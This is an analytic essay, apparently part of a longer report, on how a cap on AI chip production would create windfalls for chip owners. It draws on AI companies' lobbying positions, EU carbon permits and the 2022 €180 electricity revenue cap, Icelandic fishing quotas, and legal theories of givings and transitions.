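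Nvidia fought the bills but made some concessions as its political position worsened. An industry group it belongs to had said that tracking chips might not be technically feasible. At the end of November, Nvidia announced that foreign neoclouds would have to use its own software to track the chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, then told senators that the most advanced chips should go to American companies. When Banks pointed out that this was the purpose of the bill Nvidia had lobbied against, Huang said he did not know the bill's details.

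### OpenAI's reported change of position

OpenAI told the Trump administration in March 2025 that it supported "strict export controls" on China. By June 2026 its proposed federal framework had only one line on strengthening export controls and did not name China. *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026) reports that congressional aides and lobbyists told Politico in October that the company had stopped pushing for limits.

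OpenAI had good reason not to offend Nvidia. Nvidia had completed a $30 billion investment in OpenAI in February, and in August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first phase of an Ohio data center that OpenAI would lease. Stan also quotes a lobbyist who thought OpenAI did not want to challenge President Trump, a close ally of Huang.

The reports of a reversal in November mostly go back to one Bloomberg story. On 12 November, Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that OpenAI had privately told lawmakers it supported tighter controls on China's access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Kasanmascheff and Seyfferth (2026), in *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China*, both attribute the news to Bloomberg, so their articles do not confirm it independently. Semafor separately described OpenAI as becoming more receptive to the bills after some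 initial reluctance.

On 5 November, the week before Bloomberg's story, OpenAI published a policy blueprint for data centers that supported, in general terms, stronger controls on chips and the equipment that makes them. OpenAI argued that an American lead in chips would give developers more room to pace AI development responsibly. Bloomberg's report that OpenAI had privately told lawmakers it favored tighter controls still rests on anonymous sources.

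The politics had changed in those three weeks. On 29 October, the New York Times reported that Huang had a close relationship with a woman whom American officials considered a Chinese intelligence asset. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Huang resigned on the day of Bloomberg's report, though Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. OpenAI's chips and its financial ties to Nvidia barely changed between October and November, so they cannot explain OpenAI's change of position. A weaker Nvidia and a new Congress are more plausible causes, but Bloomberg's sources said OpenAI had been considering the measures for months.

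### Pacing and the charge of regulatory capture

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter asking governments to "pace" the development of the most advanced AI. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, found some support for the letter's concern that AI systems may soon automate AI research.

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". The news outlet ETV Bharat reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

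Pacing could have the opposite effect on chip owners from a production cap, because slower training would reduce demand for chips and lower rents. A company that wanted only to make its installed chips more valuable would have little reason to ask for pacing.

Anthropic might have other selfish reasons, and critics were accusing it of regulatory capture before the 2026 proposals. In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A slowdown could preserve the leading companies' advantage, and safety rules tend to burden small companies more. If testing and outside evaluators cost $20 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it on them, while one with $100 million would spend 20%.

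Amodei replied to Sacks that Anthropic had supported exemptions for small companies, such as the one in California's SB 53 for developers with under $500 million in annual revenue. Such exemptions address the complaint about costs fairly well, but a growing company would lose its exemption around the time it became a serious competitor to the leading developers.

In 2026 critics accused Anthropic of lobbying to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities* (Chen, 2026) reports Amodei's denial. The accusation is serious if true, because a ban would help companies that sell access to closed models, as Anthropic does. The company faced criticism again in October after its draft AI bill leaked, according to *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026).

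Other opponents objected on national grounds. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Trump thought the proposal would benefit China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy to contain China.

Anthropic's best reply may be that pacing would delay its own models along with everyone else's. ANI also reported that Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators before any competitor did. As with DuPont, a company's response to measures that would cost it money helps show whether it believes in the risks, and Anthropic's willingness to accept some costs is evidence that it does. But those costs could be a good investment if a slowdown kept competitors behind Anthropic for several more years.

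AI companies that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had tried to create an exemption for AI. An exemption might let competitors delay a dangerous model without fear of a lawsuit, but it might also let them agree to produce less and charge more unless a regulator supervised the agreement.

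### Restrictions on data centers

The proposed moratorium on data centers could also favor incumbents, but OpenAI has been asking for expansion instead. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, urged the government in a letter to congressional leaders to secure a dedicated supply of chips, data centers and energy for running advanced AI. He compared this supply to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the oil that the United States stores for emergencies.

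In November, OpenAI argued in *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure* that more computing capacity in the United States would lower the cost of AI. It published the document two days after voters approved limits on data center construction in dozens of ballot measures. According to Shapero's *OpenAI rebrands data centers as ‘compute campuses,’ unveils new framework*, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of the electricity and infrastructure its projects need and to publish its water and power use. OpenAI also asked Congress to speed up improvements to the power grid.

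This fits the prediction for a fast-growing tenant, which needs new data centers more than it benefits from the scarcity of old ones. So does Anthropic's support in 2025 for a large American expansion. The big cloud companies' spending suggests they would also oppose a moratorium, though spending is weaker evidence than a stated position.

### Comparing the explanations

The table shows the companies' positions on the other measures. A dash means the evidence here does not settle a company's position, not that the company is neutral.

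| Company | Diffusion Rule | GAIN AI Act | Chip bills of 2026 | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | – |
| Microsoft | Wanted looser limits | Supported | – | – |
| Amazon | Its trade group objected | Reportedly supported | – | – |
| Google | Objected to the burden | – | – | – |
| Meta | Its trade group objected | – | – | Zuckerberg doubted the need |
| Oracle | Opposed | – | – | – |
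| xAI | – | – | – | Musk agreed |
| OpenAI | Wanted more countries in the top tier | – | Reportedly supported from November | Altman agreed |
| Anthropic | Supported, wanted it stronger | Supported | Supported | Amodei proposed it |

The companies' chip holdings explain little of their positions. A cap should appeal to a company with many chips and modest plans for growth, and none of the nine fits that description, because all are either expanding quickly or selling to companies that are. The large holders' support for the GAIN AI Act suggests that they preferred getting more chips to having chips become scarcer, though that may change if they stop growing.

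Chip sales explain Nvidia's positions well, since every export limit threatened some of its revenue. They may also help explain why Amazon, which designs its own chips, was willing to see Congress restrict Nvidia. But they don't explain the positions of Microsoft and Oracle, which rent out Nvidia's chips.

Competition from China could explain why Anthropic and OpenAI favored export controls, because Chinese developers compete with them directly. It is a weaker explanation for Google and Meta, which face the same competitors but were less vocal. It also does not explain why Anthropic would ask for a slowdown that might let Chinese companies catch up, unless Anthropic expected China to slow down too.

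Anthropic's positions, including its support for pacing, fit best with a belief in the risks of AI. On export controls, that belief is hard to separate from self-interest, since the company gave both safety and American dominance as reasons. Pacing is a better test because it has an obvious downside for the company, even if it might bring a commercial advantage later.

Nine companies are too few to settle which explanation is right. Six of them took a fairly clear position of their own on the Diffusion Rule. If each had chosen by tossing a coin, any given explanation would have a 1 in 64 chance of predicting all six positions and about an 11% chance of predicting at least five. With four unrelated explanations, there would be a 37% chance that at least one predicted five or more by luck.

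The companies' choices are not independent either, because several of the nine own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, and several are one another's largest customers. Their public statements also leave out private lobbying, as the reports about Amazon and OpenAI show.

Companies' responses to a draft production cap would be much better evidence of their motives, especially if governments published several versions. A company that supported a cap only if existing holders could replace worn-out chips at ordinary prices would probably be seeking the scarcity rent. One that supported the same limit with an auction or a windfall tax would have a stronger claim to be acting on principle.

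## European power plants and the recovery of windfall profits

Twice since 2005, European power companies have made large unexpected profits from plants they had already built. First, governments gave them free permits to emit carbon dioxide, and electricity prices rose by much of the permits' value. Then a gas shortage in 2022 sharply raised the income of wind, solar and nuclear plants whose costs had not changed, and the EU limited how much of it their owners could keep. A government that wanted to recover the windfall on AI chips could copy parts of the responses to both windfalls. Because many companies use their own chips, it would also have to estimate what those chips would rent for.

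### Why free permits raised electricity prices

The EU Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, limits emissions from individual power plants and factories, whereas Kyoto set limits for whole countries. A company must hand over one permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, and can sell any it doesn't need. In the first three years governments issued more than 2.2 billion permits a year, about 60% of them to power companies. They gave almost all of the permits away for free, largely to win the support of big emitters.

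A power company that uses a free permit gives up the money it could have made by selling it, which economists call an *opportunity cost*. If a coal plant needs €17 of permits to generate a megawatt-hour (1,000 kilowatt-hours) of electricity, its owner could switch the plant off and sell those permits instead. The owner will therefore run the plant only if the price of electricity covers both the fuel and the €17.

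In a wholesale electricity market, the most expensive plant needed to meet demand sets the price for every plant. *CO2 cost pass-through and windfall profits in the power sector* (Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen, 2006) puts emissions at about 0.48 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour for a modern gas plant and 0.85 for a typical coal plant. If permits cost €20 per tonne and a gas plant sets the price, the price of electricity rises by €9.60 per megawatt-hour. The table shows what each plant gains, assuming that it generates as much as before and that free permits cover all its emissions.

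| Plant | Cost of permits per MWh (€) | Gain with free permits (€) | Gain if it buys permits (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 0 | 9.60 | 9.60 |
| Gas | 9.60 | 9.60 | 0 |
| Coal | 17.00 | 9.60 | −7.40 |

Sijm and colleagues estimated how much of the permit cost companies passed on by comparing electricity prices for delivery in 2006 with the cost of fuel and permits on each day of 2005. In Germany, they estimated that prices rose by 117% of the permit cost at peak hours and 60% at other times. The Dutch figures were 78% and 80%. The method assumes that only fuel and permit costs affected electricity prices. Gas prices were rising in 2005, which may explain why the German peak figure exceeded 100%. The estimates also depend heavily on the months included, since the Dutch peak figure was only 38% for January to July.

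Sijm and colleagues also compared hourly German power prices in 2005 with those of 2004 and found that the 2005 prices followed the permit price closely for much of the year. In September, a public argument over passing on the cost of permits made power companies more cautious for a while. CE Delft's *Does the energy intensive industry obtain windfall profits through the EU ETS* estimated that refineries and steelmakers passed on nearly all of their permit costs too.

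Sijm and colleagues estimated that, with permits at €20 each, Dutch power companies made windfall profits of €300 million to €600 million a year, about half the value of their free permits. British power companies gained an estimated £800 million a year, even though they had to buy some of their permits. They would have broken even with free permits for 45 million tonnes, a third of the 134 million tonnes they received.

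### What auctions left with the owners

From 2013 most power producers had to buy their permits, mainly at auctions, though some poorer EU countries could still give some away. The auctions moved the value of the permits from companies to governments, and gave companies little reason to raise electricity prices again, because prices already included most of the permits' cost. Governments' income from auctions across the system rose from about €15 billion in 2020 to almost €30 billion in 2022, according to the European Commission.

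The auctions did not reduce the nuclear plant's €9.60. In a simulation of Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands, Sijm and colleagues found that emissions trading would raise power companies' profits by €13.6 billion a year if the market were fully competitive and demand did not fall. Free permits accounted for €7.7 billion of this. The other €5.9 billion came from higher electricity prices, and companies would have kept it even if they had bought every permit. The gain from higher prices shrank to €1.7 billion when customers responded strongly to prices, and disappeared when the largest companies used their market power.

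An installed chip is like a nuclear plant in that it needs no permit under a production cap and earns more because the cap limits the supply of competing chips. If governments auctioned the right to buy new chips, they could collect the scarcity rent on those chips, but the owners of old chips would keep theirs. Giving those rights away instead would not help customers who rent chips, because owners would still charge the market price.

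### The €180 limit

In August 2022, after Russia had cut its gas deliveries, gas in Europe cost more than €230 a megawatt-hour, compared with an average of around €20 in the previous decade. Gas plants often set the price of electricity, which rose above €350 a megawatt-hour in the main markets, where it had usually been between €40 and €60. These figures come from the European Commission's *Review of emergency interventions to address high energy prices* (2023).

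EU governments agreed in October to limit what producers with low running costs could earn. The limit ran from 1 December 2022 to 30 June 2023:

payment = megawatt-hours sold × (price received − €180)

The EU's revenue cap covered wind, solar, nuclear and lignite plants, among others, but left out gas and hard coal, because their fuel could cost more than €180 per megawatt-hour. Governments could let producers keep a tenth of their revenue above the cap, and Germany did, according to KPMG (2023).

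The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/1854* (2022) justifies its €180 limit by what investors could have expected. Before the war, average peak-hour prices and investors' expectations of them were well below €180, and the full cost of building and running the plants was also lower. The Council left a margin above both so that the limit would not make any reasonable investment unprofitable. Officials did not have to work out each plant's normal income, but the margin let plants keep a substantial part of their windfall. For example, a nuclear plant that had expected €60 and sold at €350 would have gained €290, paid €170 and kept €120.

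The limit applied only to money a producer received. A wind farm that had agreed years earlier to sell its electricity at €70 owed nothing, however high the market price went. Its customer benefited from the low price, like the AI developer with a fixed chip lease in the earlier example.

### What governments expected and collected

Governments expected to raise more than €50 billion, including €23.4 billion in Germany and €11 billion in France. Many had assumed that prices would stay very high, but average prices fell below €80 a megawatt-hour in the first months of 2023. The EU limit applied to revenue above €180 a megawatt-hour, so it would have brought in €170 at a price of €350, and nothing if that price fell by about half.

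When governments reported to the Commission in early 2023, only two could say how much the new limit had raised. Bulgaria had collected about €163 million for December, and Lithuania about €10 million by 9 March. Kai Jan Krainer, a Social Democrat, later told the Austrian Parliament that ministers had promised €2 billion to €4 billion but collected €255 million. Another speaker accepted that figure but attributed the shortfall to high forecasts and the welcome fall in prices, and said that Germany and Spain had missed their forecasts by more.

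A separate EU levy on oil, gas, coal and refining companies raised over €28 billion, according to Agence Europe's *Revenue collected from mandatory solidarity contribution totals more than EUR28 billion*. It took at least 33% of a company's taxable profit above 120% of its 2018 to 2021 average. A company whose profit rose from an average of €100 million to €300 million would pay at least €59.4 million. The levy could cover all of 2022, while the electricity limit generally began only in December, when the worst of the energy crisis was nearly over. The levy's larger receipts are therefore weak evidence that taxing profits works better than limiting revenue.

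### National differences and investment

The EU rule was a minimum, and governments applied it very differently. Seventeen set a limit below €180 for at least one kind of plant, with Spain's at around €67. Seven applied their limits to sales before December 2022, and eleven planned to continue beyond June 2023. By then, only the low limits were still raising much money.

The Commission concluded that these differences had made investors uncertain, and that some national rules had discouraged long-term contracts. The worst rules charged producers for income they were only assumed to have received. For example, a wind farm might sell at €70 under an old contract while the market price is €250. If its government takes 90% of revenue above €100 and assumes that the farm received the market price, the farm owes €135 on electricity it sold for €70.

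The Commission advised against extending the limit, but its evidence on investment was thin. It had not checked the governments' figures, and it relied on complaints and a public consultation without measuring how many projects companies had cancelled. Many critics of the limit also had money at stake. SolarPower Europe's *European Commission Report on Market Revenue Cap* (2023), for example, welcomed the decision on behalf of the solar industry.

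For new plants built with public support, the Commission preferred *two-way contracts for difference*. The government and the producer agree on a price in advance, and the producer pays the government the difference when the market price is higher and receives it when the market price is lower. Under a chip cap, governments could attach such a contract to each new chip. If the agreed rent were $2.00 an hour and the market rent $2.50, the owner would pay the government 50 cents an hour. Owners of chips installed before the cap would not have signed these contracts, so governments would need another way to charge them.

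### Estimating rent on chips used in-house

A revenue limit needs a recorded sale. To address part of this problem, the EU regulation required governments to stop producers from avoiding the limit by selling within their own group, and allowed officials to use reasonable estimates. But electricity is metered, and exchanges publish its hourly price. When Meta uses an H100 to choose which advertisements to show, it doesn't bill anyone for the computing. The advertising income also depends on Meta's software, data and staff, so it can't be used to measure the chip's contribution.

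A limit that covered only rented chips would also make it harder for newcomers to rent them, because cloud companies would have a new reason to keep chips for their own use. Suppose the government took 90% of any rent above $2.00 an hour. A cloud company that rented out a chip at $2.50 would keep $2.05, so it would do better to use the chip itself even if its own project were worth only $2.10 an hour.

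To avoid this, the government could charge an owner as though it had rented its chips to itself:

charge = chips × hours × 90% × (market rent − allowed rent)

Officials would count each company's chips by model, which a monitored cap would require anyway, and then look up what unrelated tenants paid for similar chips in clusters of similar size. The result would depend heavily on the market rent they chose. The table applies three H100 prices from October 2026 to a company with 100,000 chips, each in use for 7,008 hours a year, and an allowed rent of $2.00.

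| Measure of market rent | Rent per hour ($) | Annual charge ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed rentals | 2.74 | 467 |
| Median advertised price | 3.53 | 965 |
| Amazon's reserved blocks | 5.97 | 2,504 |

Completed rentals are the best of the three measures, since an advertised price may attract no renter and Amazon's price includes its service. Even a charge based on completed rentals could be too high for a company that will use its chips for years, because long contracts cost much less per hour. The average price of long-term contracts over several months would be a fairer measure, though there are fewer of these contracts to average.

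The allowed rent would have to fall over time. In the earlier valuation example, rent without a cap would drop from $2.50 an hour to about $1.05 by year four, so a cap that held it at $2.50 would be worth $1.45 an hour to the owner. A rent limit fixed at $2.00 would recover only 50 cents of that. Governments could base a declining schedule on contracts signed before anyone expected a cap, much as the Council looked to pre-war prices, and add a margin for error.

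When a company leases a chip to an unrelated company, officials should base the charge on the actual rent, or they would repeat the mistake of charging for assumed income. An owner that had leased out a chip at $1.61 would owe nothing while the allowed rent was $2.00. If the chip's market rent was $2.50, the tenant could pay the charge on the 50 cents above the allowed rent.

Taxing profits would avoid having to price chips, because a company that used its own chips would show its lower costs as higher profit. But many AI companies' profits would change a great deal even without a cap, and a tax could not easily separate the windfall from profit from a successful product. A developer with a valuable stock of chips and large losses would pay nothing.

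### How companies could avoid the charge

Most simply, a company's cloud division could lease chips to its AI division for $2.00 an hour and report no excess. Tax authorities deal with similar arrangements by substituting the price unrelated companies would have agreed on. This is harder when few unrelated companies rent clusters of the same size.

Unrelated companies could disguise the rent too. A cloud company could charge $2.00 for the chip and 50 cents for "support", or accept a low rent in exchange for shares in the customer. Cloud companies already combine chip deals with investments in AI developers, so an official would struggle to tell a disguised payment from an ordinary partnership. Two cloud companies could also lease chips to each other at low rates.

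Large owners might try to lower the market rent. If a company rented out 1,000 chips at 50 cents below the going rate, it would give up about $3.5 million a year. If this lowered the official measure of market rent by 10 cents, the company would save $631 million on a million chips used in-house. Officials would therefore have to exclude suspicious deals and prevent a few large companies from supplying most of the prices.

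If the government charged only for hours of use, owners could also avoid the charge by under-reporting those hours or leaving chips idle when the work was worth less than the charge. Respondents to the EU consultation warned that very low limits could likewise lead power companies to generate less. Charging for every hour a chip was available would remove the incentive to leave it idle, because doing so would not reduce the charge.

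### Whether recovery would deter investment

Investors who see a government take one windfall may expect it to take the next, and so may build less. Europe had good reason to worry about this in 2022, because it needed more wind and solar plants to replace Russian gas.

The objection is weaker under a binding chip cap, because the cap sets how many new chips companies can buy. Recovery would reduce that number only if it made the permitted chips unprofitable. In the earlier example, a new chip costs $30,000 and is worth $66,800 under the cap. A company that expected to pay a levy with a present value of $30,000 would still gain $6,800 by buying the chip. If the chipmaker could charge whatever buyers would pay, an expected levy would lower its price, but it would still sell every permitted chip as long as that price covered its costs.

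A levy announced early could help the cap by making it less profitable to stockpile chips before the deadline, but it would still put some investment at risk. If the cap limited only the number of chips, a levy that took most of the gain from better designs would discourage chipmakers from developing them. It could also discourage data centers from buying the new cooling and power equipment they need to keep old chips running. Companies might be less willing to build chip factories for use after the cap, especially if the government had changed the levy's rate several times or applied it to past years.

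## Icelandic fishing quotas and whether holders owe payment

A levy that leaves investment unharmed could still be unfair to the companies that pay it. Icelanders have argued about this kind of fairness for decades. In 1984 their government gave fishing vessel owners free *quotas*, rights to catch a share of the country's fish, and the quotas became very valuable. Iceland now charges yearly fees on the catch, and in 2025 its parliament voted for changes that could nearly double the fees. AI companies would have a better defense against a similar charge because they bought their chips at market prices, but the cap would still be what raised the chips' value.

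### From catch records to private wealth

In the early 1980s Iceland had more fishing boats than its cod stocks could support. The government limited the total catch and divided it among vessels according to their catches over the previous three years. The quotas went to the vessels' owners, so the crews who had caught the fish received nothing.

A 1990 law made the quotas permanent and freely tradable. Each quota is a percentage of the total catch the government allows each year. If the limit for cod is 200,000 tonnes, a company with 1% of the cod quota may catch 2,000 tonnes. It can also sell its share or lease out its catch allowance for a single year. More profitable companies bought out others, and some villages lost most of their quota when local owners sold. The law now stops any one company from holding more than 12% of the total by value.

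The Act also declares that the fish stocks are the common property of the Icelandic nation and that a quota gives its holder no ownership or irrevocable right. In practice, the law let holders sell their quotas for large sums, and much of the later argument comes from this mismatch.

### Two fishermen without a quota

Erlingur Sveinn Haraldsson and Örn Snævar Sveinsson had a boat and a fishing permit but no quota. The authorities refused to give them any, so they had to lease it from existing holders at prices they could hardly afford. In 2001 they went fishing without quota to force a court ruling on the system. The courts convicted and fined them. They then complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, a group of experts that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

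In October 2007 the Committee found, with several members dissenting, that Iceland had violated Article 26 of the covenant, which guarantees equality before the law. The majority accepted that Iceland could limit the catch to protect the stocks, and that dividing it according to past catches might have been reasonable for a while. But it objected to the permanent privilege that the 1990 Act created. When original holders stopped using a quota, they could sell or lease it at the market price instead of returning it to the state for fair redistribution. The Committee asked Iceland to compensate the two men and review the system.

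According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Follow-up Jurisprudence* (2008), Iceland refused to pay the fishermen because everyone else without a quota could then demand the same. The government also thought it might have to compensate quota holders if it took their quotas back, even though Icelandic law said the holders did not own them. The fishermen replied that possible claims by others were no reason to deny theirs. They also argued that reform would do less economic damage than the government feared, because putting every quota up for sale would lower the price. It is doubtful that the price would fall, since the total catch would stay the same and the former holders would be bidding to get their quotas back.

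In 2009, after its banks and then its government had collapsed, Iceland asked for more time. The Government of Iceland (2012) reported that by 2012 the Committee had stopped following the case and judged Iceland's response partly satisfactory. Ministers had proposed laws to let more newcomers in, but the quota system was still in place.

The Committee's finding does not bind governments as a court judgment would, and it concerned a resource that is common property under Icelandic law, a status AI chips do not have. The difference between a temporary and a permanent privilege is still relevant to chips. If a cap let owners keep their chips until they wore out, it would favor them for several years. Adding a permanent right to replace those chips, which owners could sell, would bring the cap much closer to what the Committee condemned.

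### The fishing fees

Iceland began charging a fee on catches in 2004, twenty years after it had given the quotas away. In 2012 the government almost trebled the fee to ISK 13 billion, then about €84 million, as Towers, in *Iceland Trebles Price of Fishing Tariffs*, reports. Vessel owners said this would have serious consequences for companies and fishing communities, and the next government reduced it. Under a 2018 law, the fee is a share of the estimated profit on each kind of fish:

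fee per kilogram = 33% × (value of the catch − cost of catching it)

The dispute in 2025 was about the value of the catch. Many Icelandic companies process their own fish, so the recorded price may be what one part of a company charges another. For example, a hypothetical company that records its cod at ISK 300 a kilogram and spends ISK 200 to catch it would owe a fee of ISK 33, which is 33% of the difference. If the market price is ISK 400, one-third higher than the recorded price, the fee should be twice as much, ISK 66.

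The minister in charge, Hanna Katrín Friðriksson, called her bill a "correction" that would reflect the real value of the catch, according to Iceland Monitor's *Heated debate over proposed fishing fee hike went late into the night* (2025). The resulting Act, Alþingi's *Lög um breytingu á lögum um veiðigjald, nr. 145/2018 (aflaverðmæti í reiknistofni)* (2025), uses average prices on Icelandic fish markets for cod and haddock. It uses Norwegian prices for herring and blue whiting, and 80% of the Norwegian price for mackerel. Officials setting a rent for chips that companies use in-house could borrow this method, including the discount for goods that are not quite comparable.

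Ministers said the fees raised ISK 10 billion (roughly €70 million) in 2024 and could now raise ISK 18 to 20 billion, according to The Reykjavík Grapevine's *Government announces changes to fishing fees* (2025). Atvinnuvegaráðuneytið's *Samantekt atvinnuvegaráðuneytis á áhrifum frumvarp til laga um breytingu á lögum* (2025), a summary by the industry ministry, estimates that Brim, one of the largest fishing companies, would have owed ISK 2.14 billion for 2023 under the bill instead of ISK 1.11 billion. If the industry's total was about the same in 2023 as in 2024, Brim paid around a ninth of it.

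Iceland Monitor's *Revised Fishing Fee Bill introduced in Parliament* (2025) reports that small operators and fishing towns complained during the consultation, and that the government increased the allowances. Under the Act, a company can deduct 65% of the first ISK 15 million of its yearly cod and haddock charge, and 45% of the next ISK 55 million. A boat owner charged ISK 15 million therefore pays ISK 5.25 million, while a company charged ISK 500 million pays ISK 465.5 million. For the five species with new prices, companies pay 85% of the fee in 2026 and 95% in 2027.

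The opposition fought the bill through 160 hours of debate, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Iceland passes new fishing fee law within a divided country*. Iceland Monitor's *Fishing Fee Bill approved* (2025) reports that the government's majority then used a rarely invoked rule to end the debate and passed the bill on 14 July with no opposition votes. Fisheries Iceland, the industry association, warned that jobs would leave the country. The fish have to come from Icelandic waters, but companies could process them elsewhere. The association also complained that nobody had properly studied the bill's effects. This complaint has some force, since the Act orders a study of fishing towns that is not due until the end of 2027.

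Iceland charges the fee to whoever lands the fish. A company that bought its quota at the full market price last year pays the same rate as one that has held its quota since 1984. The fee recovers some of the income from the quotas, but it collects nothing from people who have already sold theirs, such as a family that received a quota for free and sold it in 2000.

### Risk and the unearned gain

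The basic argument for charging holders is that they did not earn the gain. Icelandic owners had built boats and caught fish, but their quotas were valuable because the government kept other people from fishing. Similarly, a cap would raise the value of existing chips without any work by their owners.

Holders can reply that they took a risk. AI companies bought chips in 2025 while Michael Burry was predicting that the chips would soon be worth very little. But the companies accepted that risk in return for the profit they then expected, and a cap would give them a windfall on top of that profit.

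The reply is stronger if buyers knew a cap was possible. In the earlier valuation example, a chip was worth $23,700 without a cap and $66,800 with one. Buyers who thought a cap had a one in ten chance would pay about $28,000. This would be a fair bet, since they would lose $4,300 if the cap never came and gain $38,800 if it did. If the government took the gain but left buyers to bear the loss, it would make the bet unfair after they had placed it. It could avoid this by announcing the charge as soon as it proposed the cap, because buyers would then have no reason to pay more than $23,700.

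### The equal claim of those left out

Haraldsson and Sveinsson had as good a claim to the nation's fish as any vessel owner. Latecomers to AI have no comparable claim to installed chips, because companies designed, built and sold those chips and nobody else had a right to them.

Latecomers would lose the freedom to buy new chips. Before the cap, a new developer could order chips from Nvidia, as Microsoft did. Afterward, it might have to rent them from Microsoft at a price the cap had raised, much like a fisherman who must lease quota from the people the law protects from his competition.

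The cap would also limit incumbents' purchases, and a fast-growing company might lose more than a startup. But incumbents would own chips that had gained value, while a latecomer would face the same limit with nothing to offset it. Latecomers' claim therefore supports a charge on the windfall, but not taking the chips away.

### Charging for what the government gives

Governments usually have to pay when they take someone's property. Bell and Parchomovsky (2001), in *Givings*, argue that a government that pays for takings should also charge for *givings*, the benefits it confers on particular owners. American courts justify compensation partly on the ground that a few people should not bear costs that the whole public ought to share, and Bell and Parchomovsky apply the same reasoning to benefits.

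They also argue that a government makes worse decisions if it ignores the gains it creates. Suppose a city can build a highway exit for $1 million, plus $2 million to compensate people whose land it needs. Nearby property would gain $5 million in value, but the city would collect only $100,000 of this in tax. The city would lose $2.9 million on the project, so it rejects it, even though the exit would leave people $2 million better off overall.

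This argument is less convincing for a chip cap. The highway exit creates something useful, whereas much of the chip owners' gain would come from their tenants. In the fourth year of the valuation example, the owner gains $1.45 an hour from the cap and the tenant loses the same amount. A government that counted only the owner's gain would overestimate the cap's value. The reason to charge the owner would be fairness or revenue.

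Bell and Parchomovsky propose several tests for deciding when a government should charge. The table applies them to Icelandic quotas and to installed chips.

| Test | Icelandic quotas | Installed chips under a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Would the reverse act be a taking? | Unclear: Iceland thought it might owe compensation for taking quotas back | Probably not: governments rarely pay owners for new competition |
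| Does the benefit go to a small, identifiable group? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the same act take something from others? | Yes, the freedom to fish without a quota | Yes, the freedom to make and buy new chips |
| Could the holder refuse the benefit? | Yes, by turning down the quota | No, the market price rises anyway |

The first test is the hardest for a chip charge to pass. Bell and Parchomovsky would charge for a benefit only if the reverse would be a taking. If a government lifted a cap and chip prices fell, owners would probably get no more from a court than Dublin's taxi licence holders did. But Bell and Parchomovsky define takings more broadly than courts do, and include some indirect losses of value. They also describe indirect gains, such as the rise in house prices when a government closes a nearby power plant. A chip owner's windfall would be a gain of this kind, because the cap would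 apply to factories and affect existing chips only indirectly.

These tests matter more for the moral question than for the legal one. A legislature could tax the windfall even if the owners did not owe it in Bell and Parchomovsky's sense. The last test is another reason to charge owners yearly instead of all at once, since they can't refuse the benefit.

Charging chip owners for the benefit would also reduce lobbying. If they expected to hand over most of the windfall, they would have less reason to campaign for an unnecessary cap or to defend one that was no longer needed.

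### Kaplow's case for leaving gains and losses alone

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow reaches a different conclusion in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986). He treats a change in the law as a business risk, like a natural disaster or a change in the market. He argues that investors should bear the losses and keep the gains, because they will then consider the risk before they invest.

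For example, a company can buy a chip for $30,000. The chip is equally likely to earn $36,000, if the law stays the same, or $10,000, if the government restricts its use. On average it will earn $23,000, so the company should not buy it. If the government promised to make up any loss from the restriction, the company would buy the chip, and taxpayers would cover the loss on a bad investment. Kaplow sees no economic reason to treat gains differently from losses, so he opposes charging winners as well as compensating losers.

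The economist Thomas Miceli replied that owners can influence the government but not the weather. In one of his examples, as adapted by Bell and Parchomovsky, a woman owns a building whose second floor the city may take without compensation. The city will take the floor only if it is worth more to the public than to her. She can spend $1,001 on decoration that makes it worth $1,000 more to her. This would normally leave her $1 worse off, but it also lowers the chance of losing the floor from 50% to 49%, which is worth another $510. An AI company might similarly move hospital records onto chips it expected a treaty to shut down, so that inspectors would hesitate to switch them off.

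Bell and Parchomovsky extend this reply to gains. An owner who hopes for a free benefit may put off useful investment to make the benefit more likely.

A chip cap raises a further difficulty for Kaplow's view. If investors could keep the whole windfall, they would have reason to stockpile chips before the cap, which would work against its purpose. Such foresight is often useful, though, as when a merchant stores grain before a bad harvest and makes the shortage less severe. A charge announced early would discourage stockpiling chips.

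Even if Kaplow is right, his argument would let chip owners keep the windfall only if they also received no compensation when the same government restricted how they could use their chips.

### Settled expectations and first use

Some holders planned their finances around the existing rules. An Icelandic company that borrowed to buy quota in 2010 had to cover a fee that nearly tripled two years later. Icelandic law had always specified that quotas were not property, and the government had charged a fee since 2004, so buyers had fair warning that they might have to pay something. They had much less warning of how much, because successive governments kept changing the amount.

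Chip owners have had no such warning. A law that created a cap could provide it by stating from the start that owners had no right to the resulting rise in value and by publishing the charge. That would still be unfair to a company that had bought chips at the higher price just before the law passed, because, like the last buyers of New York taxi medallions, it would have paid the windfall to someone else.

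Holders may also argue that they were there first. The philosopher Luc Bovens has defended some grandfathering of emission rights using John Locke's argument that people can claim part of a common resource by working on it, as long as they leave enough, and as good, for others. Countries that built factories when the atmosphere seemed able to absorb their emissions could say that they met this condition, and that a later limit should therefore take some account of what they had invested.

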